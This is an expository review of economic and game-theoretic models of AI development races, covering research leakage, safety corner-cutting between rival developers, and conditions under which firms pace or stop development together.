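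Kokotajlo argued that a gradual takeoff could still let one party dominate the world, an argument he later corrected in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He thought it plausible that a 30-year technological lead was enough during and after the Industrial Revolution, though not for much of earlier history. He assumed that the necessary lead shrinks as progress speeds up, so progress 10 to 100 times faster would cut it to between four months and three years. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. He also expected a leader to be able to keep one for a few years, because a company can guard its ideas better than a whole economy can, and spies would have only months or years to steal them instead of decades.

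The flaw was in the last step, where the conversion from six points to 60 assumes that A is still six months ahead once progress has sped up. Suppose A's lead consists of six secret ideas and B learns one new idea a month. If published discoveries then start arriving at ten a month, B can cover six ideas in 18 days. To stay six months ahead, A would need 60 secret ideas. Kokotajlo concluded that, if the leader produced only a small part of overall progress, keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century.

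A's own research would add to its secrets, but perhaps not fast enough. Suppose B relies only on publications in the earlier case, where nine tenths of the leader's new ideas are public. After a year of fast progress, A is about 19 ideas ahead, three times its old lead, but B needs less than two months to catch up.

Whether A has become more powerful depends on whether its lead in ideas or its lead in time matters. A commenter on the review suggested that the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo agreed that this might be a better model. On that view, A's position has improved over the year, though by a factor of three rather than ten. Kokotajlo still thought that a corporation doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a several-year takeoff would probably have enough of an advantage. The correction therefore weakens the case for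 a lone winner most where research is widely spread and openly published.

### What leaks do to research

Leaks also affect how much research a developer wants to do in the first place. The standard model of spillovers comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two firms first choose how much research to do and then compete by choosing how much to produce. If a firm does research x and its rival does y, its cost of making each unit falls from C to

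C − x − βy

where β is the share of the rival's research that leaks, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). There is no prize for being first and no research jump, only a gradual fall in costs.

A rival's research makes the rival a stronger competitor, which takes sales from a firm, but the part that leaks makes the firm more efficient. In the model, the net effect on the firm's output is proportional to 2β − 1, where β is the share of the research that leaks. The research therefore lowers the firm's output when less than half of it leaks and raises output when more than half does.

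If the firms decide separately, neither considers how its research affects the other. If they agree on research budgets but still compete for customers, they do less research that harms the other firm and more that helps it. Cooperation therefore lowers research when β is below 0.5 and raises it when β is above 0.5. Suppose, for example, that the highest price any customer would pay is 70 above the starting unit cost, the price falls by 1 for each extra unit sold, and an amount x of research costs x².

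| Share that leaks | Research per firm, deciding separately | Research per firm, deciding together | Fall in unit cost, separately | Fall in unit cost, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8.8 | 20 | 8.8 |
| 0.5 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 28 | 20 | 56 |

Full leakage halves the research each firm does, because much of the benefit goes to a competitor. But each firm's costs still fall as much as they would with no leakage, since it also gets everything the other discovers. So a drop in research spending is poor evidence that progress has slowed if developers are also learning more from each other.

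The last row also matters for proposals for AI developers to cooperate. When research leaks freely, an agreement to share it nearly triples the fall in costs, from 20 to 56. Such cooperation would speed up AI progress unless the developers also agreed on limits. In an erratum to the same paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) suggest that generic early-stage research leaks more than work on a specific application, so this acceleration seems most likely in joint basic research.

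Both firms in the model start level, so it can't show how leaks affect a lead. Suppose A is three points ahead, and its research adds two points a month while B's adds one. Without leaks, A is 15 points ahead after a year, and B would need another 15 months to reach the level A has then. If half of each firm's research leaks to the other, A gains 2.5 points a month and B gains 2. A's lead after a year is then nine points, which B can cover in four and a half months, so B is much less likely to give up.

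However, when research leaks, A loses less ground by pausing for a month to test. Without leaks, the pause leaves A two points further back relative to B than if it had kept going. With half of the research leaking, the difference is one point, because A still learns from B during the pause and B learns nothing new from A. Even so, leaks leave A with fewer months to spare for testing.

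## Models of corner-cutting: when a developer trades safety for speed

A developer can save time by testing less, an option that the patent-race models don't include. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added this option in a very simple model, and several later models of AI races build on it.

### When the best score always wins

Each team in the model has a level of AI-building capability that it can't change. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, whatever safety levels the other teams chose. Otherwise, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

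A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − η, where η is its enmity towards the rival. If η is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if η is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity represents the prize structure, and is lower when the runner-up keeps more of the prize.

Suppose everyone can see that developer A is ahead of developer B by an amount Δ. If A chooses safety s, B can overtake only by choosing a little less than s − Δ, which is then roughly what winning is worth to B. Letting A win is worth (1 − η)s. Overtaking therefore pays whenever s is above Δ/η, so A chooses exactly

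s = Δ/η

or complete safety if Δ/η is more than 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, A's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the enmity cuts that to 40 percent. B never wins in this version, but A has to take the risk because B is close.

Armstrong and colleagues also model teams that know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and μ, where a high μ means skill matters more than corner-cutting. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance by about ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth sη, where η is enmity. But the team wins 1/n of the time, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(ηn), so more teams and more enmity both reduce safety.

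The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know more. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races between the top two. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which happens less often than a close race. Adding teams can reduce the danger in this case, because it makes it less likely that all of them are weak. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

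However, full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if skill matters little and enmity is low. With two teams and both μ and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent when the teams know each other's skill and 78 percent when each knows only its own.

I would not generalize far from the warning about information, because it assumes that the best score always wins. Under that rule, a tiny cut in safety can take a team from losing everything to winning everything, so the payoff jumps without any jump in research. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post written partly with Nuño Sempere, calls this jump a "cliff" and says it causes the race to the bottom in such models. However bad a disaster would be, the gain from winning the whole prize outweighs an infinitesimal increase in the chance of disaster.

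### When luck can decide the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced the cliff with a slope. In their model, two states compete for a powerful military technology, and the one with the lower score sometimes wins. The chance that A wins is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × (A's score − B's score)))

where m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A score lead of 0.1 gives A a 55 percent chance when m is 2, 73 percent when m is 10 and 99 percent when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns back into the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

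A simplified illustration shows how m affects safety. Two developers know each other's capability, and enmity is 1, so each maximises its chance of winning times its own safety. If A cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by mP(1 − P)ε, and each unit of that chance is worth s. The cut costs Pε, because A's safety matters to A only if A wins. The two sides balance when

s = 1 / (m(1 − P))

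Two evenly matched rivals each have a 50 percent chance of winning, so each chooses a safety level of 2/m, or complete safety if m is 2 or less. Their safety level falls from 1 when m is 2 to 0.5 when m is 4 and 0.2 when m is 10.

If A has a capability lead of 0.5 and m stays at 10, A can take more care and chooses 0.49, while B chooses 0.13. A wins 80 percent of the time, and the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 58 percent. The table below shows the chance of disaster for other values, calculated from the same equations. The last row is the limit in which the better score always wins.

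| Decisiveness | Level rivals | Lead of 0.5 | Lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| m = 4 | 50% | 39% | 15% |
| m = 10 | 80% | 58% | 18% |
| Better score always wins | 100% | 50% | 0% |

Unpredictable research jumps lower m, because a developer that is slightly ahead today can't be confident of winning. This greatly reduces corner-cutting between evenly matched rivals, because saving a month on testing adds little to either one's chance of winning when both could make the next breakthrough.

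But with a lead of 1, A would be perfectly safe in a race without luck, since B couldn't catch it even by dropping every precaution. If luck can put B in front, B has a reason to cut precautions for a chance of winning, and A may have a reason to cut its own to protect its lead. This is why A should skip its test in the earlier coin-toss example, even though it is three months ahead. Luck therefore makes saving a month less valuable to close rivals and more valuable to distant ones, so the claim that unpredictable progress makes races safer depends on the race being close.

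By contrast, jumps that everybody can foresee change the gap between developers but not m. If B's new data centre will eliminate A's lead of 0.5, the chance of disaster at m = 10 goes back up from 58 to 80 percent.

The argument also depends on luck being independent of corner-cutting. Suppose breakthroughs come from running many experiments, and a developer can run more of them by skipping safety tests. Skipping tests then gives it more chances at a breakthrough, and unpredictable jumps may make skipping them more attractive.

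Payoff jumps push the other way from luck. When a threshold or a government prize widens the gap between winning and losing, enmity rises, and level rivals choose

s = 2 / (mη)

Halving enmity therefore raises their safety as much as halving decisiveness. With m at 10, their safety is 0.2 when enmity is 1, 0.4 when it is 0.5, and complete when it is 0.2. The effect can be larger when one developer leads. With A ahead by 0.5, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 58 to 15 percent.

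Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find something similar when states can only race or pause. Their contest has the same form, with an uncertainty parameter that is the inverse of m. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and pausing removes that danger at some cost in speed. At full enmity and equal capability, their formulas make a mutual pause stable when m is 10 if each state thinks a catastrophe would cost it at least 1.6 times what winning is worth. When m is 5, a cost of 0.8 times is enough. A state would pause even against a racing rival at 8.9 times in the more decisive race and 2.2 times in the less decisive one. (Somebody still wins safely when both states pause, so a pause in this model is closer to careful development than to a ban.)

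### Is it better to know where the rival stands?

Once luck plays a part, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in decisive races. In simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues with an enmity of 0.9, this is the case when m is above about 6, while public knowledge is safer at lower values. When capabilities are public, close rivals know that a small cut in safety could win the race, but this matters less as luck grows. When capabilities are private, a weak state keeps taking risks in the hope that its rival is weak too, and it responds more slowly to a fall in m.

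Frontier developers publish benchmark scores, so they know a good deal about each other. Whether that is dangerous depends on m, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers must search a wide space of ideas, and high when the new technology refines an existing one. Developers both look for new methods, which sounds like the low case, and train larger versions of known designs, which sounds like the high case.

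They also expect m to rise as a race nears its end, and cite the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast well how much time remained. It spent heavily and later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The team had done the calculations and found this improbable. The United States had also entered the war by 1942, which made losing the race worse, so the case fits rising enmity as well as it fits rising decisiveness.

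Their example of the danger of secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of missiles by 1959, so the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to its own 40. This news should have slowed the build-up if fear of being behind was driving it, but the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The example is mostly about how many weapons a state built, and gives little evidence about the safety it gave up to build them sooner.

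### A rival's caution, and the number of rivals

Developer A's choice also depends on how safe B's system would be, because A has more to lose from B's victory if B is careless. The forum post turns this into a condition that doesn't depend on a particular contest. A should move resources from safety to speed only if

(relative fall in A's chance of being safe) / (relative rise in A's chance of winning) < (relative loss to A if B wins)

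The relative loss compares what A expects if B wins with what A expects if A wins, allowing for the chance that either system fails.

Suppose developer A has a 50 percent chance of beating developer B, and A's system has an 80 percent chance of being safe. Skipping a test raises A's chance of winning to 55 percent, a relative rise of 10 percent, and lowers its system's chance of being safe to 78 percent, a relative fall of 2.5 percent. The fall divided by the rise is 0.25, and A should skip the test if this ratio is smaller than its relative loss from B winning. A values a safe success by B at 70 percent of its own. If B's system also has an 80 percent chance of being safe, A's relative loss is 0.3, so A should skip the test. If B is more careful and its system has a 96 percent chance of being safe, the loss is 0.16, so A should run the test.

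A reckless rival has the opposite effect, but only up to a point. In the post's example, the rival is likely to win and likely to cause a disaster. A can raise its chance of winning to one half, but only by becoming just as reckless. Commenters corrected the post's arithmetic and found that A should cut corners until its chance of winning reaches one quarter, then stop. This holds however reckless the rival is, provided A cares only about whether the AI is safe, not who builds it. Matching the rival's recklessness would be pointless, since A's victory would then be no safer than the rival's.

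*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. If more firms share the same total resources, they devote more of that total to speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

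In the model, firms expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the market has fewer firms than a critical number. Above that number, they keep racing even though they expect to lose from reaching AGI. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

For example, suppose that success is worth $100 billion to the winner, that a catastrophe costs every firm $300 billion, and that AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing one. Reaching AGI is then worth 70 − 90, or minus $20 billion, and a firm with no rivals wouldn't build it. But one of five equal firms expects to lose $76 billion if it races and $90 billion if it quits while the other four carry on. (Its exit would also slow the race a little and make it safer, which the example ignores.)

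More computing power or money per firm always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on safety depends on the critical size. Extra resources make AGI more dangerous when the number of firms is above that size, and safer when there are few firms, because each can then do more safety work while also moving faster. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a market with two or three developers and improve it in one with ten. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can gain by credibly committing to caution, because its competitors then slow down. The forum post's inequality suggests something similar, since losing to a careful rival is less bad.

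All of this assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, which fits the AI industry poorly because the runner-up releases its model a few months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead make overall safety a weighted average, with weight γ on the winner's safety and 1 − γ on the loser's. As the loser's weight grows, each side benefits less from its own care, so it takes less care. In the simplified illustration, evenly matched developers choose a safety level of 2γ/m. If both developers' safety counts equally, γ is one half, and they choose half the safety level they would if only the winner's counted. With m at 4, this raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 75 percent.

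### Why the follower takes more risk

In the illustration with m at 10, B's safety falls from 0.20 when it is level with A to 0.13 when it is 0.5 behind and 0.11 when it is 1 behind. B's carelessness harms it only if it wins, so it has less to lose from cutting safety when it is less likely to win. The race as a whole still becomes safer as the gap grows, because A takes more care and B seldom wins.

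This pattern depends on enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, B's safety rises from 0.40 to 0.57 when B falls 0.5 behind. A is now very likely to succeed safely, and B doesn't want to spoil that success because it gets half the value. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. When rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The prize structure therefore matters at least as much as the size of the gap for predicting a follower's behavior.

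When enmity is high, a leader's caution can tempt the follower to race, a situation Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Suppose that in their model enmity is at its maximum, m is 10, A leads by 0.2, and a catastrophe harms each state twice as much as winning benefits it. If both states pause, B has a 12 percent chance of winning. If A pauses and B races, B's chance rises to 38 percent, so B races. A knows this and still prefers to pause, because it is still more likely to win and doesn't want to add to the danger. The chance of catastrophe is then about 6 percent, all of it from B.

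Economists have a separate explanation of why laggards gamble, in which "risk" means variance in a firm's own progress and involves no danger to anyone else. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two firms with fixed research budgets that choose between two research paths. They succeed or fail together if they take the same path, and independently if they take different ones.

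Suppose that path X works half the time, path Y works 40 percent of the time, and firm B is one step behind firm A. If B follows A along X, the gap never changes. If B tries Y while A takes X, it has a 20 percent chance of catching up (X fails and Y works) and a 30 percent chance of falling two steps behind (X works and Y fails). B loses ground on average by trying Y, but it has no chance of catching up if it copies A. The leader would like to copy the follower because that preserves its lead, as the leading boat does in a two-boat sailing race. In equilibrium both firms randomise, but the leader chooses the better path more often, so the gap tends to grow.

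Cabral's main result applies when the leader is far ahead and the two paths are almost equally good. If one path is much better, both firms take it, so the numbers above show how tempted the follower is, but not necessarily what it would do. Cabral also thought the result might change with more than two firms, and frontier AI has more than two.

*R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader picks a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2004), patient players take risks when far enough behind and play safe when far enough ahead. Under a further condition, both take risks while the race is close, so one of them soon pulls ahead. These models suggest that followers may produce a disproportionate share of research jumps, because followers look for them.

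Followers' systems won't necessarily be more dangerous, since an unusual research path could be safer than the usual one. But safety researchers will probably have spent more time on the leader's kind of system, and their tests may not work on the follower's. Skipping a test often saves a predictable month without adding variance, and in those cases Cabral's argument gives a laggard no particular reason to skip it. The argument that a laggard has little to lose does give it a reason. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests how people in the follower's position behave.

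### What depends on choosing only once

In *Racing to the Precipice* and the models by Emery-Xu and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues, each party chooses its level of safety once, and then one party wins. Chance determines how far ahead anyone starts. Real developers choose again with every model, and cutting corners on one helps determine who leads later. Fudenberg and Koh's model does let firms revise their speed at every date.

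This matters most for the finding that a clear lead makes a decisive race safer, because a one-shot model includes the lower risk once a developer is ahead but omits the risk taken to get ahead. In the illustration with m at 10, each of two evenly matched developers has an expected payoff of 0.10. A developer that is 0.5 ahead expects 0.39, and one that is 0.5 behind expects 0.03. If A could gain that 0.5 lead before the race by doing something dangerous while B stood still, it would accept up to a 74 percent chance of immediate disaster. If the chance were above 52 percent, gaining the lead and then racing would together be more dangerous than a race between evenly matched developers.

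A commenter on the forum post raised a related objection, that most of the pressure comes from the steady reward for having a slightly stronger AI. The race would then resemble a game of hundreds of rounds, with no need for a single finishing line, in which each round's money and power go to those who invested most in capability. Developers whose revenue depends on their latest model are in roughly this position. Luck in the final breakthrough would do little to restrain them, because they cut corners to win the next quarter's customers.

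Repetition also gives developers ways to be more careful. A leader that can watch its rival can test thoroughly while the rival is far behind and hurry only if the gap closes. Developers can also test for as long as the others do. Armstrong and colleagues describe teams reducing safety to the minimum, a little at a time, in response to each other. Such teams could also respond to each other's restraint, but a model in which each team chooses only once can't represent this. Public knowledge of capabilities might then be useful even in a decisive race, since developers have to see restraint to reward it.

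The static comparison is more reliable for a developer's last decision before an advance that would actually end the race. A close rival, a decisive contest and a large gap between winning and losing each make skipping the test more tempting at that point. For earlier decisions, we can't even use the single-choice models to determine whether a larger lead makes the race safer overall.

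## Models of shared catastrophe: when rivals race and when they slow together

Unlike the single-choice models, the two papers by Fudenberg and Koh let rivals watch each other and respond. Since a disaster ends both firms' profits, each has a selfish reason to want the other to slow down, and may be willing to slow down in return.

### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm can change its speed, from zero to one, at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. The safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, slower than a firm's top speed, and both firms face a hazard rate λ while the more advanced one is above it. A firm with capability a, whose rival has capability b, earns profit at the rate

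e^(αa − βb)

Development costs nothing, and each firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

A firm that follows the racing strategy always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, which resembles what several AI executives called for in 2026, two firms that are level with each other stay exactly at the threshold and advance at speed g. If firm A is ahead, it usually waits at the threshold while firm B races to catch up, because a follower below the threshold adds no danger.

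Suppose both firms start at the threshold and the hazard above it is constant. With an interest rate of r, each dollar of current yearly profit is worth

Both race: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Both pace: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

For example, suppose a firm at full speed gains one point of capability a year, and the threshold rises by half a point a year. Each firm earns $100 million a year, α is 0.5, β is 0.3 and r is 0.25. (Here r must be larger than α − β, or the value of racing safely forever would be infinite.) Pacing is then worth more to both firms than racing once the hazard above the threshold exceeds 10 percent a year.

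| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Value to each firm if both race | Value to each firm if both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,000 million | $667 million | Racing only |
| 15% | $500 million | $667 million | Racing and pacing |
| 30% | $286 million | $667 million | Pacing only |

The 10 percent figure comes from comparing what the firms earn when both race with what they earn when both pace, so it isn't enough to predict which they will do. Pacing also becomes an equilibrium at 10 percent, because a firm that starts racing from a tie can guarantee itself at least the value of joint racing. But racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 25 percent here. Between 10 and 25 percent, both firms would be better off if they both paced, but they may still race.

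The two cutoffs differ because of what B does when A slows down. If both slow down, A loses some of its own growth but is harmed less by B's growth. If B races regardless, A bears the whole loss, so only a greater danger would make it slow down. Fudenberg and Koh prove that these three regions also exist when the hazard rises gradually. They assume that strategies depend only on the current position, and that both firms know the threshold and the hazard. If instead A believed the hazard was 15 percent and B believed it was 5 percent, B would see no reason to slow down.

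Fudenberg and Koh show that when profits grow quickly enough, both firms can earn more by taking turns to develop above the threshold than by pacing. The example above meets this condition. Two firms that cooperate for profit might therefore accept more danger than pacing would involve.

### What a lead or a jump does to pacing

Suppose the hazard is 15 percent and A is at the threshold, one point ahead of B. If A paces, B needs two years to catch up. For every $100 million of A's current yearly profit, pacing is worth $516 million if B also paces once it catches up, but only $425 million if B keeps racing, compared with $500 million if A races on immediately. So A's decision depends on what it expects B to do in two years.

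If A is two points ahead, pacing is worth only $434 million even if B eventually joins in, so A races. A switches from pacing to racing at a lead of about 1.2 points. In the single-choice models, a larger lead often let A be more careful without losing the race, but here A has to give up its lead to get B to pace, so a larger lead gives it more to lose. If the hazard is above 25 percent, though, a leader at the threshold waits for B no matter how far ahead it is.

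A research jump can end pacing even if the hazard and the profits stay the same. Suppose a published discovery suddenly takes both firms one point above the threshold. If they paused, they would still be exposed for two years while safety research caught up. At a hazard of 15 percent, firms that are level with each other will wait at most 15 months, so they keep racing. At 30 percent, they would wait up to 34 months, which is long enough for safety research to catch up.

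A sudden rise in hazard at the threshold makes pacing easier to sustain, provided the firms haven't already gone far past it. A gradual rise can also work. With the numbers above, a hazard that starts at zero and grows by 4.4 percentage points for each year of racing has the same effect on the equilibria as a jump to 15 percent. Faster safety research also favours pacing. If the threshold rose by 0.8 points a year instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall from 10 and 25 percent to 4 and 10 percent.

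We can apply a more general theorem from the same paper to payoff jumps. It considers firms that pace under the threat that if any firm stops pacing, a permanent race will start. If the hazard is low enough for that threat to be credible, the firms can pace permanently only if joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing at every capability level they will reach.

Suppose each firm's profit rises tenfold when it passes a certain level, and the hazard is 15 percent. If that level is one point away, pacing is worth $5.1 billion to each firm and racing $4.2 billion, because pacing delays the extra profit by only a year and then protects it. If the level is five points away, pacing delays the profit by five years and is worth $2.01 billion, while racing is worth $2.16 billion. Firms can therefore have reason to abandon an agreement when the jump in profit is distant that they would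 keep if it were near. This calculation assumes that each firm sees the other speed up and responds at once, so neither can reach the level first.

### Hidden progress

Developers use their newest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between when a firm builds a model and when that model becomes visible, earns money and creates danger. In the example, a firm that secretly races for a year gains half a point on a pacing rival. When the rival finds out, it can race too, but it can't remove the lead.

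Pacing can survive a longer lag when the hazard is higher. The limit is about 11 months at a hazard of 12 percent, 28 months at 15 percent and almost six years at 20 percent. At 25 percent and above, pacing can survive any lag because the danger alone deters a firm from racing secretly. Joint racing is possible at every hazard in this version, which uses a weaker definition of equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, such as by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Because their model limits how fast a firm can progress, it may understate how often those evaluators would need to report. A firm in the model needs a year to build a hidden lead of half a point, but a research jump could produce one in a week. If there were also a large prize for being first, that week might decide the winner. The model also leaves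 out the danger from systems that a developer uses only internally, which would give a firm racing in secret another reason to hesitate.

### When stopping is permanent

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop. A firm that stops can never restart, and the danger ends once both have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, we can calculate bounds on how far the frontier will go. The lower bound is where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. The upper bound is where a firm would stop if it believed its rival was about to stop at the same level. At that point, the proportional gain in profit from a further advance is smaller than the added chance of disaster. If one firm stops there, the other sees it and has no reason to go on alone. Both can work this out in advance, so neither goes further.

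The table shows one of the paper's examples. The hazard starts at 20 percent a year and rises by about half each year of racing. Each firm earns a share of a prize that grows with its own technology.

| Share taken by a firm one year ahead | Earliest the frontier can stop | Latest it can stop | Chance of disaster by the latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (always an even split) | 1.0 years | 1.0 years | 22% |
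| 73% | 1.9 years | 3.5 years | 78% |
| 88% | 1.6 years | 4.7 years | 94% |

A steeper reward for being slightly ahead raises the upper bound, as we would expect from a payoff jump. The lower bound eventually falls, because a firm whose rival is far behind already has most of the prize and gains little by going on. In the 73 percent case, there is an equilibrium in which both firms continue to the upper bound. With perfect information and rational rivals, the race is therefore certain to stop, but possibly very late.

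These results depend on the danger ending when development does. If the danger remains, Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm stops only when the proportional gain in profit from advancing is less than

(yearly rise in the hazard) / (r + current hazard)

Suppose the interest rate is 10 percent and the hazard rises by five percentage points a year. The right-hand side is 0.5 when the current hazard is zero and 0.17 when it is 20 percent. A firm that gains 30 percent a year from advancing would stop at zero hazard but continue at 20 percent, because a firm that already faces a high hazard has less future profit to protect. A foreseeable jump in hazard could therefore stop firms just before they reach it. After the jump, a high but steady hazard would give them no reason to stop.

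### Slow news and distrust

A firm may also learn late that its rival has stopped. Suppose that racing leads to disaster after one year on average, that each firm earns $100 million a year, and that the interest rate is 10 percent. A firm's profit rises by 65 percent with each year of its own progress and falls by 22 percent with each year of its rival's. Stopping together now is worth $1,000 million to each firm, while racing forever is worth $118 million. If one firm stops and the other never does, the firm that stops gets $74 million.

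If each firm knows that the other is rational, a firm gains by stopping first unless news that it has stopped takes more than 15 years on average to reach its rival. The safe future is worth so much that even a small chance of the news arriving before a disaster justifies the risk of stopping first. But each firm would still prefer the other to stop first. With fast enough monitoring, they race past the upper bound for an expected time roughly proportional to the average delay.

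Distrust does more damage. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. Suppose A thinks there is only an 8.3 percent chance that B would ever be willing to stop. The table gives A's expected value from three plans, in millions of dollars. Racing forever has an expected value of $118 million.

| Average delay in the news | Stop on an agreed date | Wait for proof that B has stopped | Stop first and hope B follows | Can the firms stop? |
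|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 151 | 142 | 86 | Yes, on an agreed date |
| 1 year | 151 | 165 | 107 | No |
| 6 months | 151 | 175 | 120 | Yes, if one goes first |

If a firm needs four years to learn whether its rival has stopped, waiting for proof is too dangerous, so a willing firm will stop on the agreed date. If it needs one year, each firm prefers to race a little longer and see whether the other has really stopped, so the agreement fails. One year is also too long for either firm to risk stopping first, so they race until disaster in every equilibrium. If it needs only six months, stopping first is worthwhile because a willing rival will follow soon enough.

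As detection improves, restraint therefore becomes impossible and then possible again. At this level of trust, it is impossible when the average delay is between about 28 and 7 months. Shorter delays restore it only partially. With a six-month delay, the paper's theorem only limits the chance that two willing firms will race forever to at most about 90 percent. That limit falls quickly with more trust, dropping to about 23 percent if the odds that B is willing to stop double.

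The harm from better detection comes from the combination of distrust and a permanent stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can resume at any time, and a shorter detection lag never makes pacing harder to sustain. A pause is therefore probably easier to start under imperfect monitoring if developers can reverse it quickly. Fudenberg and Koh note that their upper bound no longer holds when stops are reversible, because threats to resume could support either an earlier stop or a longer race.

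### Waiting to learn

A developer that waits may learn how to use a technology more safely. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, two states can each deploy the most capable version they know how to build, deploy a weaker version that they understand better, or wait. A state that waits has some chance of reaching the next of three levels of knowledge. At the third, the technology is safe and certain to work. But a state that waits may also lose to a rival that deploys first, or suffer a disaster that the rival causes.

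In this model, making the technology safer can increase the total danger. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states deploy their most capable version whenever the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, the less knowledgeable state can wait, and above 20 percent the leader can wait too. A safety advance that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore lead both states to deploy immediately and make the race more dangerous overall. By the same reasoning, a sudden rise in danger can make the race safer by leading both to wait. Stafford and colleagues assume that the states settle on the safest available equilibrium, so these results are the most favourable case.

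A small research jump by the follower can also be dangerous. If a follower that was too weak to gamble gains a chance of winning but remains behind, it may deploy early when enmity is high. The leader may then deploy sooner to win before the follower causes a disaster. If the follower catches up completely, both may become more careful, because the follower can now achieve the same performance with a version it understands better.

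### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination problem?

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a coordination problem, each side prefers to hold back if the other will. An agreement to hold back therefore needs punishments in a prisoner's dilemma, while in a coordination problem each side mainly needs assurance that the other will comply.

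Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, give a condition that separates the two. They define AGI as a discontinuous change in payoffs, so their model is about a payoff jump. Two countries choose between careful and accelerated development, and one of them is certain to build AGI. The first gets A, the second gets B, and acceleration by either country costs both c in extra danger. If only one accelerates, the careful country wins with probability x. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

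(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination problem if the left-hand side is smaller.

Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 40, and a careful country beats an accelerating one 30 percent of the time. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent, which is worth 0.2 × 60, or 12. If the resulting danger means a loss of 8 for each country, both accelerate. If the loss is 20, careful development by both is an equilibrium, but so is acceleration by both. Acceleration by both is always an equilibrium in this model because one accelerating country creates the whole danger and a second adds nothing to it. If the second country's acceleration added more than 12 to its own loss, that country would do better to stay careful.

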